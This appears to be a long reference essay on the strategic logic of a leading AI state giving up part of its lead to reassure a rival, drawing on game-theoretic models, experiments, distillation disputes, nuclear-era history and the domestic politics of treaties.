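The more serious problem for AI is the size of the second round. When it is worth far more than the first, an aggressive leader will give up a little now to win much more later, so Kydd's game has the same weakness as an unconditional sacrifice. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive leader, and the first step means passing up an opportunity worth 5. The stakes in the first round are then 5% of those in the second, but with trust at one in three, the game requires at least 67%.

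A leader can't prove much by giving up one month of its lead if it could still win everything it stands to gain from dominating the rival. It would do better to choose steps that each make dominance less likely or less valuable. That reassures the rival directly. It also brings the stakes of the last round closer to those of the earlier ones, so the rival can learn more about the leader's intentions from later steps.

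### Trust in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the game at Purdue University on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. The 18 sessions produced 8,046 observations. A computer paired the players at random and made each one peaceful or hostile by setting their payments. In the second round, a peaceful player earned $1 if both cooperated and $0.67 for defecting against a partner who cooperated. For a hostile player, those two amounts were reversed. Both types earned $0.33 if both players defected and nothing for cooperating with a partner who defected.

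The first-round payments ranged from a fifth of these amounts to double them. Players also knew the chance that their partner was peaceful, which was a third, a half or two-thirds. Between rounds, each player guessed whether their partner was peaceful and said how confident they were, earning $0.50 if the guess was right.

The results were in the direction Kydd had predicted. Pairs of peaceful players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes had been moderate. As the first-round stakes rose, hostile players stopped cooperating much sooner than peaceful ones, so the share of cooperative moves made by peaceful players rose from under 60% at the lowest stakes to nearly 85% at the highest. Players noticed this and trusted a partner's cooperation more when it had been riskier.

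But the effects were much weaker than the theory implies. It predicted that pairs of peaceful players would always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust. They actually did so just over 40% of the time at the best stakes, averaged across all levels of trust. Even when players had a two-thirds chance of meeting a peaceful partner, the rate peaked at 54%. At the lowest level of trust, 60% to 80% of peaceful pairs failed to cooperate, even at middling stakes.

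Many peaceful players were too pessimistic. They defected 43.4% of the time in first rounds where they should have cooperated, given how other people actually played. In one high-trust condition, defecting had an expected payoff of $0.65 and cooperating $0.91. Those who defected guessed correctly about their partners 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. Their play did not improve much with practice.

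National leaders may not act like students playing for a dollar. They may reason more carefully, but they also answer for millions of lives and might be quicker to assume the worst. The experiment also didn't include any shift in power between rounds. Yoder and Haynes otherwise made the test easy by choosing conditions that favoured cooperation.

Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face this predicament and almost always compete as a result. The experiment partly supports him, because mistrust kept many players from cooperating when they had every reason to. But other players took the risk under the same rules, which suggests that temperament matters a good deal. The effect of a leader's first step may therefore depend heavily on who in the rival's government interprets it.

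The low-trust results seem the most relevant to the United States and China. If a first step gives up a month of lead and succeeds only 20% to 40% of the time, the leader must value success at no less than two and a half to five months of lead for the step to be worthwhile. Those rates apply only when both sides are peaceful, so the true odds of success would be lower. A step that also shrinks the coming shift in power is a better choice, because it helps even if the rival misreads it.

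### Sharing discoveries while keeping the lead

A leader could also share discoveries repeatedly without shrinking its lead. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. In return, the laggard does no research of its own towards transformative AI, a breakthrough that settles the race. If either side breaks the bargain, both race from then on.

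On average, the laggard's knowledge grows as fast as it would from its own research, which it doesn't have to pay for. The leader shares only technology it has already tried, so both sides avoid the accidents that the laggard's research might have caused. The leader can also be sure of reaching the breakthrough first.

Whether both sides would keep the bargain depends on the size of the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a period of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. The results are:

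| Leader's advantage, in discoveries | Would the laggard keep the bargain? | Would the leader keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or more | Yes | No |

A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to stay out of the race. A leader three discoveries ahead will probably win anyway, so it would rather keep its discoveries and race than share them. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

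The effect appears when discoveries come quickly, each one is unlikely to be the breakthrough, and ordinary advances are moderately valuable. If ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race anyway, sometimes without any sharing. If they are worth too much, no gap keeps the laggard out.

The bargain also works only if the breakthrough matters a great deal. When Stafford and Trager reduced the loss for coming second from 4 units per period to 1, no gap between the leader and the laggard led to a bargain. The laggard would have accepted at any gap, but the leader no longer feared a race enough to share.

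This gives a leader a new reason to give up part of its lead. A leader three discoveries ahead cannot credibly promise to keep sharing. If it gave one away, it would be two ahead, and the threat of a renewed race would be enough to make it keep its word. It would still have to decide whether that is better than racing from three ahead. A leader only one discovery ahead would make a bargain less likely by giving up anything more. Nobody knows how many months of lead correspond to two discoveries for the United States and China.

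Paying the laggard money often fails where sharing discoveries would work. While the laggard stays out of the race, the gap grows and the leader has less reason to keep paying. The laggard can see that the payments will stop once it is too far behind to race, so it would rather start racing shortly before then. The leader would therefore stop paying even earlier, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the deal fails from the start. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to return to the race, and that threat makes the leader keep its promise.

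The bargain can also work under some secrecy. Even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research, the laggard may still comply when the breakthrough is far off or accidents would do serious harm. The leader can share one discovery at fixed intervals if the laggard can't see when discoveries are made. But after a run of bad luck the leader may have nothing new to share, and the laggard can't distinguish that from cheating.

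Stafford and Trager compare their model to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The original American and Soviet draft only forbade the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, and several were close enough to building a bomb that the superpowers had to listen. The final treaty guaranteed these countries access to civilian nuclear technology, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps to provide. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Some historians doubt that the treaty was a trade of technology for restraint. Security guarantees from allies also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

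The comparison is weaker for a single dominant AI state. Countries that gave up the bomb in 1968 accepted a world with five nuclear powers that could check one another, while a country that gave up pursuing transformative AI might be left with only one power that mattered. In the model, neither side can do anything more once the leader makes the breakthrough, and the laggard bears a loss in every later period. The laggard therefore relies on what it receives beforehand rather than on a promise to share afterwards.

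That makes the length of the wait very important. In the example, the breakthrough takes 25 periods of research on average, so the laggard can expect many shared discoveries first. If each discovery had a 50% chance of being the breakthrough, the wait would average five periods. China would also give up a lot under the bargain, because its companies are only months behind and would have to stop much of their most advanced work. A narrower bargain might cover only one dangerous kind of research, such as automated AI research.

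### When to start

Agreeing early is a smaller sacrifice for a leader, because it may still lose. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which either the United States or China will gain a decisive strategic advantage, leaving the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with one. Both countries are cautious, in the sense that each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them. At even odds, either would be as happy with a guaranteed 100 units as with taking its chances.

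The table gives the leading country's position. The last column shows how much of the total remains after each side receives the least it would accept.

| Chance that the leader wins | Smallest share it would accept | Average cost to it of an equal split | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | None | 98% |
| 90% | 40% | 4,000 units | 60% |
| 95% | 63% | 4,500 units | 37% |
| 99% | 91% | 4,900 units | 9% |

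If the leader has even odds of winning, an equal split gives it as much as it would win on average and removes the risk of ending up with a single unit. If its chance of winning is 99%, an equal split means giving up almost half of what it would win on average. The leader will accept an equal split until its chance of winning reaches about 92%.

The amount left to bargain over tends to shrink as the two sides learn who is likely to win. News that brings the odds closer to even could increase it, but on average by less than equally large news the other way would reduce it. The country ahead may still want to hold out, since it expects its bargaining position to improve. Its rival can offer it a larger share to settle now.

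These figures depend a lot on how cautious governments are. The amount left to bargain over at even odds would be 49% if a country's satisfaction rose with the square root of its resources instead, and zero if the country valued every unit of resources equally.

Forethought also assumes that the two sides agree on the odds. If each country put its chance of winning above 92.5%, their smallest acceptable shares would add up to more than the total, so no split would satisfy both. Such confidence would be foolish, but governments have gone to war when they were less sure of winning.

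A country that makes an early agreement will want to break it if it later becomes sure of winning. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow in proportion, so that neither pulls away, and retaliate against small breaches before anyone can make a large one. This would work only if each side could see the other's capabilities and cared enough about the future, and if no single breach could be decisive. The leader would in effect agree to the terms early and carry them out in steps. Forethought admits that a state might build up the crucial technology in secret.

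Governments have good reasons not to settle too much too soon. They would be making enormous decisions before they understood AI well, and might regret them even judged by what they could have known at the time. Their values may change, and nobody has tested the methods for monitoring such a deal. One remedy is to set a date for revising the deal. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know what the continent's resources were worth. But if power has shifted by the time of the review, the stronger side can rewrite the terms, and both sides might race beforehand to become the stronger one.

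Forethought also considers limits on how much people can sign away, and clauses that would cancel a deal if a trusted AI system later judged it badly mistaken. It discusses these mainly for private deals. Between states, a limit would work better than a cancellation clause, which a rival would see as a way for the leader to escape the deal. A limit is also easy to combine with giving up the lead in steps, since a leader that gives up two months of its lead now cannot make nearly as large a mistake as one that signs away half of all future wealth.

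Steps take time, though, and a plan with four steps six months apart takes 18 months. If there is a 10% chance in each interval that a jump in capability settles the race, the plan has a 73% chance of reaching its last step. If the chance in each interval is 30%, the plan's chance of reaching its last step falls to 34%. The rival can calculate this too, so it will discount the later steps.

A technological jump can also hurt the leader. When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, the new design made all earlier battleships obsolete. Sandhaus points out in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that this wiped out Britain's existing advantage. A leading AI state that had just given up the spare months of its lead could fall behind if its rival discovered a much better way to train models.

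A possible jump in AI capability gives the leader a reason to make its first step large, even though low trust is a reason to start small. The leader could ease this conflict by agreeing to make each concession when its best model passes an agreed test, instead of on fixed dates, so that faster progress would bring faster concessions. The test would have to cover models that its companies had built but not released, because a jump would probably appear there first. The leader could also begin with a concession that keeps working if no second step follows, such as placing some of its chips in a country it does not control.

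## Whether concessions will be exploited or arm the rival

A leader that makes concessions to earn a rival's trust must also trust the rival not to exploit them. The rival might accept a concession and keep competing, or use its new strength to demand more. A leader that has found a way to bind itself might also come under pressure to accept stricter commitments. How serious these dangers are depends mostly on what the leader concedes and how.

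### Copying American models

People who expect China to exploit any concession can point to distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict others from using their models to build competitors. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its model Claude, which it does not sell in China. It later made a similar accusation against Alibaba. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* gives the count from a letter to two senators, and The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives a later, much higher count.

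| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | April to June 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their counts should not be added together. The Alibaba traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts on their own models, according to Just Security.

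Three American security agencies made the same accusation in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. Some of their details need caution. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had copied by the middle of 2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

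At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation to the Americans as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against outright theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). An American official familiar with the talks said Washington saw distillation as the main reason for China's progress. Two people familiar with Chinese developers thought it was only one reason, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

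This conduct is good evidence of what Chinese companies do without a deal, but much weaker evidence of what China would do under a deal that gave it something to lose. The Chinese government had promised nothing when the companies broke Anthropic's terms of use to take something nobody would sell them, and the United States was restricting their supply of chips at the time. The grey market serves students, professors and hobbyists as well as AI companies, according to Lawfare, and its agents travel to poor countries to recruit real people for identity checks. The Chinese government encourages distillation in its documents, but AsiaOne found no document directing companies to use American models for it.

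The evidence is more useful for deciding what to offer. If the leader gave Chinese companies access to its models, it should expect them to train on the outputs, whatever the contract said, and the Chinese military to benefit too. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a review of more than 80 papers and patents found military researchers using outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Access is also less valuable to China than it looks, because Chinese companies already have a good deal of it.

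A promise to stop copying would have the unusual advantage that the leader could check it from home, because American companies already count suspicious accounts. If Beijing agreed to close the resellers and the traffic stayed at three million exchanges a day, Washington would know within weeks. It could not detect every well-hidden campaign, and Beijing could blame private users for what remained. Even so, the promise would be an easy first test of whether the Chinese government can and will restrain its own companies.

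### Concessions that raise the next demand

A concession can also make a rival more dangerous by strengthening it, even if the rival keeps every promise. James Fearon's *Bargaining over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) examines what happens when states bargain over something like territory, which is valuable in itself and also helps its owner win a war.

Suppose two countries divide 100 units of value every year. The leader holds 60, and its percentage chance of winning a war always equals the number of units it holds. The leader would lose 100 units by going to war, and the winner would take everything from then on. Both countries care 10% less about each year than about the one before, so all future years together are worth 1,000 units. The leader has a 60% chance of winning them, so fighting now is worth 600 − 100, or 500 units, to it.

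The rival demands one unit. If the leader agrees, it keeps 59 this year. Next year its slightly weaker position will be worth 590 − 100 = 490, which is worth 441 today. Agreeing is therefore worth 500 in total, the same as fighting. The rival makes the same demand the next year, and the leader accepts for the same reason. If the rival asked for two units at once, the leader would fight.

If the leader concedes something that does not affect the odds of a war, it will give up as much as 10 units a year, since keeping 50 a year forever is also worth 500. The rival can never get more than 10.

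| Year | Leader keeps, if payments do not affect the odds | Leader keeps, if payments shift the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 59 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 51 | 50 | 0 |

By the fiftieth year in the right-hand column, the leader would lose as much from a war as it could expect to win, so the rival takes the rest. The leader has foreseen all of this and still gives way each time. At the outset, both columns are worth 500 units to the leader, because the right-hand one leaves it more in the early years. A government that thinks mainly about the next few years might therefore choose the right-hand path, even though it eventually ruins the country.

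Fearon found that such states need not fight as long as each small transfer only slightly shifts the odds of winning a war. War becomes possible when a single piece, such as a fortress guarding a frontier, shifts those odds a lot, because its owner may refuse to give it up even if nothing else would satisfy the other side.

The argument raises a serious concern for a leader that would hand over chips or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It is less worrying for a leader whose power is growing. If the leader's chance of winning would otherwise rise by a percentage point a year, giving up a point a year only keeps the balance where it is, which is the purpose of the concession. The leader's position starts to weaken when it gives up more than it gains, which could easily happen if it overestimated how fast its lead was growing. In the example, the rival also makes every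 demand and gets everything the leader would give up to avoid war. A leader that could make the offers itself would keep more.

### The Nene engine

In 1946 the British government approved selling the Soviet Union Rolls-Royce jet engines, including the Nene, one of the most powerful in the world. Britain badly needed trade, and its trade minister, Stafford Cripps, no longer regarded the engines as secret. Rolls-Royce delivered about 55 engines in 1947.

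Soviet engineers took the British Nene engine apart, copied it and mass-produced it without a licence. It was more than twice as powerful as the captured German engines they had been using. The prototype of the MiG-15 fighter first flew in December 1947, powered by an imported Nene. MiG-15s appeared over Korea in November 1950, where some of the American naval fighters they met ran on a licensed version of the same engine. The MiG-15s outflew almost everything the Americans had there, and within a year they had forced American heavy bombers to fly only at night.

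The Soviet Union had German specialists and its own designers at work and would have built a good engine eventually, so the sale mostly saved it time. But it gained that time just before a war, and a leading state should take that risk seriously when conceding months of an AI lead.

By many accounts, the Soviet Union had agreed not to use the engines militarily. If so, Britain could not enforce that promise once the engines had arrived. The engines were also an especially poor choice of concession because they had an immediate military use, the buyer could copy them from a few samples, and Britain could not take them back. Model weights have all three problems and are far easier to copy than an engine.

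### Civilian nuclear aid

Help meant for peaceful purposes can also strengthen a rival. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, on the understanding that India would use both peacefully. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in that reactor. Amodei took the Atoms for Peace programme as his model, but Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall*, which proposes trading AI's benefits for cooperation on safety, treats it as a warning for this reason.

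In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme or acquire a bomb, even after allowing for differences such as their wealth and the threats they faced. This was especially true of countries that also became involved in military disputes. He argues that aid makes a bomb cheaper and quicker to build, so a government that had no interest in one when it accepted the aid is more tempted when a threat appears later.

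He found that from the mid-1950s to 2000, no country began a weapons programme without first receiving civilian help. But agreements were so common that nearly every country capable of such a programme had received some help, and the great majority never tried to build a bomb. The causation may also run the other way, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor.

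Other researchers see a narrower danger. Matthew Kroenig found in *Importing the Bomb* (2009) that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons after receiving especially sensitive help, such as weapon designs or plants for making bomb material. Nicholas Miller argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that the link between nuclear energy and weapons is overstated. A civilian programme makes a country more capable of building a bomb, but it also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more painful, because the country depends on foreign fuel and equipment.

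Miller's argument is the most useful of these for an AI leader. Aid seems safest when the recipient continues to need the supplier. A rival that runs its hospitals and factories on models in American data centres could lose access to them if it cheats, but not if it has the weights on its own computers. The nuclear evidence may still make AI aid look safer than it is. A power reactor does not itself enrich uranium or design a warhead, whereas a recipient can switch a general AI model from medicine to weapons research in an afternoon.

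### Pressure for further promises

Patell and Guest's third worry about their own proposal is that if the United States could bind itself, adversaries might coerce it into commitments it should refuse. A government that cannot bind itself has some protection against this, just as a robber has little reason to threaten a shop assistant who cannot open the safe. No arrangement now exists for placing a fifth of America's AI chips under foreign control, so a rival has little to gain by demanding it, but once the arrangement exists, the rival could demand two-fifths.

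The rival would need a believable threat, however, and a successful commitment makes a threat of war less believable. In the game described earlier, the rival loses 20 by attacking and 80 if the leader abuses its dominance. If a first deposit lowers the risk of abuse to 20%, the rival loses only 16 on average by waiting. If it then threatened to attack unless the leader doubled the deposit, it would lose more by carrying out the threat than by waiting.

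This reply does not work for sabotage. The rival would lose so little by carrying it out that the threat remains believable until the risk of abuse falls to about 6%. The leader should therefore expect the demands to continue for some time after the danger of war has passed. Protecting its data centres would help it refuse the demands.

Some commitments are also much harder than others to exploit for unrelated demands. Patell and Guest suggest concentrating on mechanisms that suit reasonable demands, above all respect for other countries' sovereignty. One of their examples is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. A missile that disables itself over a rival's territory is simpler, because it only has to detect its own location. A rival could hardly use that mechanism to extract concessions on trade. Chips in a foreign country are different, since the host could in principle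 seize them over any dispute, so the treaty would have to name the acts that justify seizure and prohibit it for any other reason.

But the leader could build other missiles without the narrow lock, so the rival would want to inspect the leader's arsenal, and inspection rights tend to expand.

Patell and Guest answer those who object to any concession to an adversary by saying that restraint is meant to benefit the United States. They note that at times in the Cold War the United States arranged its nuclear forces to keep the peace rather than to win a war. By the same reasoning, a leading state should refuse any further commitment whose disadvantages outweigh the danger it removes, even if the state could easily bear them.

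### Safer ways to pay

The obvious answer to Fearon's problem is to offer the rival things that add little to its military strength. Justen lists many candidates, including money, electricity grids, new medicines and early-warning systems.

Money is the simplest concession. A rival that cannot buy advanced chips can turn money into AI only slowly, although even a payment for hospitals frees some of its own budget for chip factories. The larger problem is that China is not short of money, so a payment would have to be huge to change its decisions.

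Medicines are safer still to share, provided the leader ships the drugs but keeps the model that designed them. They are unlikely to reassure a government that fears for its survival, but they could save many lives, which is a good reason to share them anyway.

Defensive tools come closer to what such a government wants. The leader could share patches for software that both countries use, or a narrow model that detects new diseases. Some defences are dangerous to share, though. Justen warns that better missile defences could upset nuclear deterrence, as Gorbachev feared the US Strategic Defense Initiative would.

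The leader can also keep the power to withdraw a benefit. It could offer a model that is one to three generations old, run it in its own data centres, limit its speed and cut off access at any time. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that current export controls do not cover large-scale distillation. The leader would therefore have to write its own limits into the deal. Cutting off access would stop future use, but the rival would keep whatever it had already copied.

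The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained the most elaborate arrangement of this kind. Under a rule that Patell and Guest describe, any party could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025, and the sanctions returned as designed. But the rule could not erase what Iran had learned about enrichment or remove the uranium it had enriched almost to weapons grade. The rule also had not protected Iran when the United States abandoned the agreement in 2018, while Iran was still keeping to its limits.

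Iran's experience points to a conflict in any such concession. A benefit that the leader can withdraw is safe to give because the leader can stop it if the rival cheats, but it is a poor reward because a dominant leader could also stop it whenever it liked. Justen notes that revocable benefits need more credibility than irrevocable ones. If the leader protects itself fully against exploitation, the rival must again take its promise on trust.

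Releasing a concession in stages divides the risk of being exploited between the two sides. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The reactors' key nuclear parts were to arrive only after inspectors had accounted for its past activities. North Korea kept the plutonium freeze for eight years while secretly buying equipment to enrich uranium. Staging did not prevent this cheating, but it limited the damage, because when the deal collapsed the United States and its partners had lost the oil but had not handed over the parts.

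Sharing in stages also works less well towards the end. Suppose a leader promises 40 units in four equal parts, and the rival could gain 15 by cheating. The rival has good reason to comply while two or more parts remain, but when only the last 10 units are left, it gains more by cheating. The leader can avoid this by continuing the transfers indefinitely, so that the rival always has something to lose. But then the rival must believe that the leader will keep sharing after becoming dominant.

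### When the rival wants a share of power

Justen distinguishes sharing benefits, which leaves the balance of power between the two countries roughly unchanged, from sharing power, which shifts it. A rival might accept benefits in return for a small favour, such as closing down illegal resellers. If asked to stop its own advanced AI programme, it may want a share of power, because it would otherwise give up its best protection and depend on whatever the leader chose to send.

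The example at the start of this reference shows how much power that could mean. In it, two countries divide 100 units, each would lose 10 by going to war, and the leader expects its chance of winning to rise from 50% to 95%. The leader will keep a promise only if it retains at least as many units as it would expect to have after a war.

| Share promised to the rival | Highest chance of winning at which the leader keeps its promise |
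|---|---|
| 15 | 95% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 40 | 70% |
| 45 | 65% |

The rival could get 40 by fighting today, so it will not settle for less. A share of 40 will last only if something keeps the leader's chance of winning at or below 70%. The leader can provide the 40 units as money, medicine or anything else, but choosing a more attractive form will not make its promise credible.

This need not start Fearon's slide. With a 30% chance of winning, the rival could expect only 20 from a war, so it would be foolish to fight when it already had 40. Its demands would start to climb only if the yearly payments made it stronger. A leader that has to share power should therefore try to hand over a fixed amount once, and make the continuing payments in things that do not add to the rival's power.

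The kind of power conceded also matters. Justen's examples are model weights, offensive weapons and a veto over important decisions about advanced AI. Weights and weapons would make the rival stronger at once, and the leader could never get them back. A veto is much safer to give because the rival cannot copy it or use it elsewhere. But a dominant leader could ignore a veto, so it is weakest when the rival would need it.

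The best concession may be to let the rival keep power it already has. Justen suggests that China could halt its most advanced work without dismantling the programme, so that it could start again if the United States broke the agreement. The United States would then hand over nothing that could arm China. But this would protect China less over time if the United States kept advancing. A programme that paused eight months behind would restart 32 months behind after two years, assuming that American progress continued at today's pace. The United States would also have to slow down, share older discoveries as in Stafford and Trager's bargain, or accept another safeguard, such as destroying part of its computing power if the deal collapsed.

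Offering a rival concessions to stop also gives it a reason to build more before it stops. Justen warns that countries might speed up their AI programmes to gain bargaining power. Hughes faced the same problem in the 1921 naval talks, so he based his ratios on the fleets as they stood at the time, including unfinished ships. An AI agreement could likewise count only the chips each side had before talks began, if inspectors could establish the number.

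The leader can also concede less by asking for less. China would probably want a share of power in return for ending its whole advanced AI programme, but it might accept benefits such as money and medicine for giving up one dangerous line of research, or for leaving American data centres alone. If so, the leader could secure part of China's acquiescence without giving up any of its lead, and save the months it can spare for demands that those benefits cannot meet.

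## Why voters, legislators and companies resist paying in advance

A concession that would make a country safer can still fail because many of the people who have to approve it would lose from it. Suppose an American concession costs three AI companies $10 billion in total and cuts the chance of a war with China from 2% to 1%. If the war would do $10 trillion of damage, the concession's expected benefit is $100 billion, ten times its cost. But that benefit averages about $300 per American, while the companies lose an average of more than $3 billion each and know who is responsible.

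Nobody could see the benefit of the concession afterwards. In 98 cases out of 100, there would have been no war even without it. In one case it prevents a war, but nobody can tell that case from the other 98. In the remaining case the war happens anyway, and voters turn against the president who gave something to the enemy. A president facing an election therefore has little reason to make the concession, even though it is good for the country.

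### The atomic secret

Five weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Secretary of War Henry Stimson advised President Harry Truman to trade away part of the American lead in atomic weapons. *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945) proposed a direct offer to the Soviet Union. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do the same. It might also lock up the bombs it had if all three promised never to use one without the others' consent. The three could then share the peaceful benefits of atomic energy.

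In July Stimson wanted to disclose very little until Russia became freer, and to use the American head start to bring that about. By September he thought demanding such changes would only cause resentment. He accepted that the United States would be gambling on Soviet good faith and might help the Soviets get their first bomb sooner. But he saw more danger in negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", because the Soviets would grow more suspicious and work harder on a bomb of their own.

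Truman's cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September and split. Robert Patterson wrote in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that he agreed thoroughly with Stimson, while James Forrestal, the navy secretary, firmly opposed the idea. The day after the meeting, newspapers carried a distorted account in which Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, wanted to give the Russians the secret of the bomb. In a national survey that month, about 85% of Americans wanted their country to keep the bomb to itself for as long as possible. On 8 October Truman told reporters that other countries would have to work out how to build it on their own.

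In December 1945, as Secretary of State James Byrnes prepared to discuss scientific exchanges in Moscow, leading senators protested to Truman that the United States should share nothing until inspectors were in place. Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservative senators trusted, to present the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch proposed an international authority to control all dangerous atomic work, under which no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet government replied that the Americans should destroy their bombs first, so each side wanted the other to make the first concession.

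Meanwhile, Congress was making a bill by Senator Brien McMahon much stricter. The original had encouraged sharing basic science, but after news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, senators replaced those provisions with controls on information. The McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August, forbade exchanging information with other countries about the industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It cut off even Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Any American promise to share in the future now depended on another vote in Congress.

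A bolder offer might have failed too. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme three weeks before Stimson wrote, and Soviet spies had already obtained details of the American design. But refusing to trade the lead did not preserve it for long. Stimson had guessed that the Soviets would need four to 20 years, and they tested their first bomb in August 1949, just under four years after he wrote.

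### Who can sell a concession to voters

Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the claim that only a hardliner like Richard Nixon could have made peace with communist China. In spring 2017 they asked 1,200 American adults about a fictional president in 2027 facing a dispute with China in the Arctic. Some people read that he was a hawk and others that he was a dove. Half then learned that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises, and half that he had changed nothing. According to Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020), the withdrawal raised disapproval of the dove by 35.4 percentage points and of the hawk by 12.

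Participants seem to have assumed that a hawk would make peace only if it served the country, but hawkish and dovish presidents alike lost support at first. When participants learned that China had responded well, they rewarded the hawk but still penalized the dove. A leader who makes concessions in advance may wait years for such a response, and could face several elections in the meantime.

The advantage may be smaller for a real president whom voters have already judged. Mattes and Weeks (2018) thought Donald Trump's reputation could help him win support for talks with North Korea, but Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz were sceptical.

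The other country's leader also matters. In a 2019 follow-up with 1,455 people, Americans were less willing to support reconciliation with a foreign hawk because they doubted that the other country would keep its side of the bargain. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that hawks are best placed to make peace in democracies and doves in autocracies, where leaders do not have to persuade voters. His two cases, Reagan with Gorbachev and Israel's Menachem Begin with Egypt's Anwar Sadat, both fit this pattern. The drawback for an AI lead is that a hawkish American president could most easily win support at home for the concession, but would also give China the most reason to suspect that it faced an aggressive leader.

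Recent polls suggest that any president would struggle to win support for giving up part of an AI lead. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were still split on whether the country should slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk, and many of Trump's voters wanted to keep the lead. In November a press release, Common Dreams' *New Poll* (2026), announced that voters wanted to pause Nvidia's chip sales to China. It appeared during a scandal over the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, so some of the support for a pause may fade. Neither result shows what voters would think of an agreement in which China also gave something up.

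Politicians and officials may be harder to move than voters. Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, observes that opposition to selling AI chips to China is one of the very few positions that unite Democrats and Republicans. But Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, found noticeable differences over China among the officials and experts who advise politicians. They surveyed nearly 500 American foreign policy professionals and interviewed more than 50. Many participants complained of groupthink or "hawkflation", and about a quarter of those surveyed reported instances of professional pressure. A president might therefore hear fewer arguments for a concession than advisers privately find convincing.

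### What senators charge for a treaty

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) uses a formal model and the history of four arms control agreements to examine what presidents have to give in exchange for those votes.

In the model, politicians disagree about how much military strength is worth, and most senators know less than the president about whether the other country will cheat. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of resources and spend 20 of them on arms. They compete for a prize, and each gets a share equal to its share of their combined arms. A treaty would cut each country's arms spending to 10. If both comply, each saves 10 units and still gets half the prize. If only one complies, it saves 10 units but gets only a third of the prize.

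| Value of the prize to the politician | Gain from the treaty if the rival complies | Gain if the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 45 (dove) | 10 | 2.5 |
| 80 (moderate) | 10 | −3.3 |
| 120 (hawk) | 10 | −10 |

A dovish president wants to spend less on arms anyway, and so gains from an arms treaty even if the rival cheats. A moderate senator therefore learns nothing about whether the rival will comply when a dovish president signs. A hawkish president would not sign knowing that the rival would cheat, so a hawk's signature gives the senator some evidence that the rival will comply.

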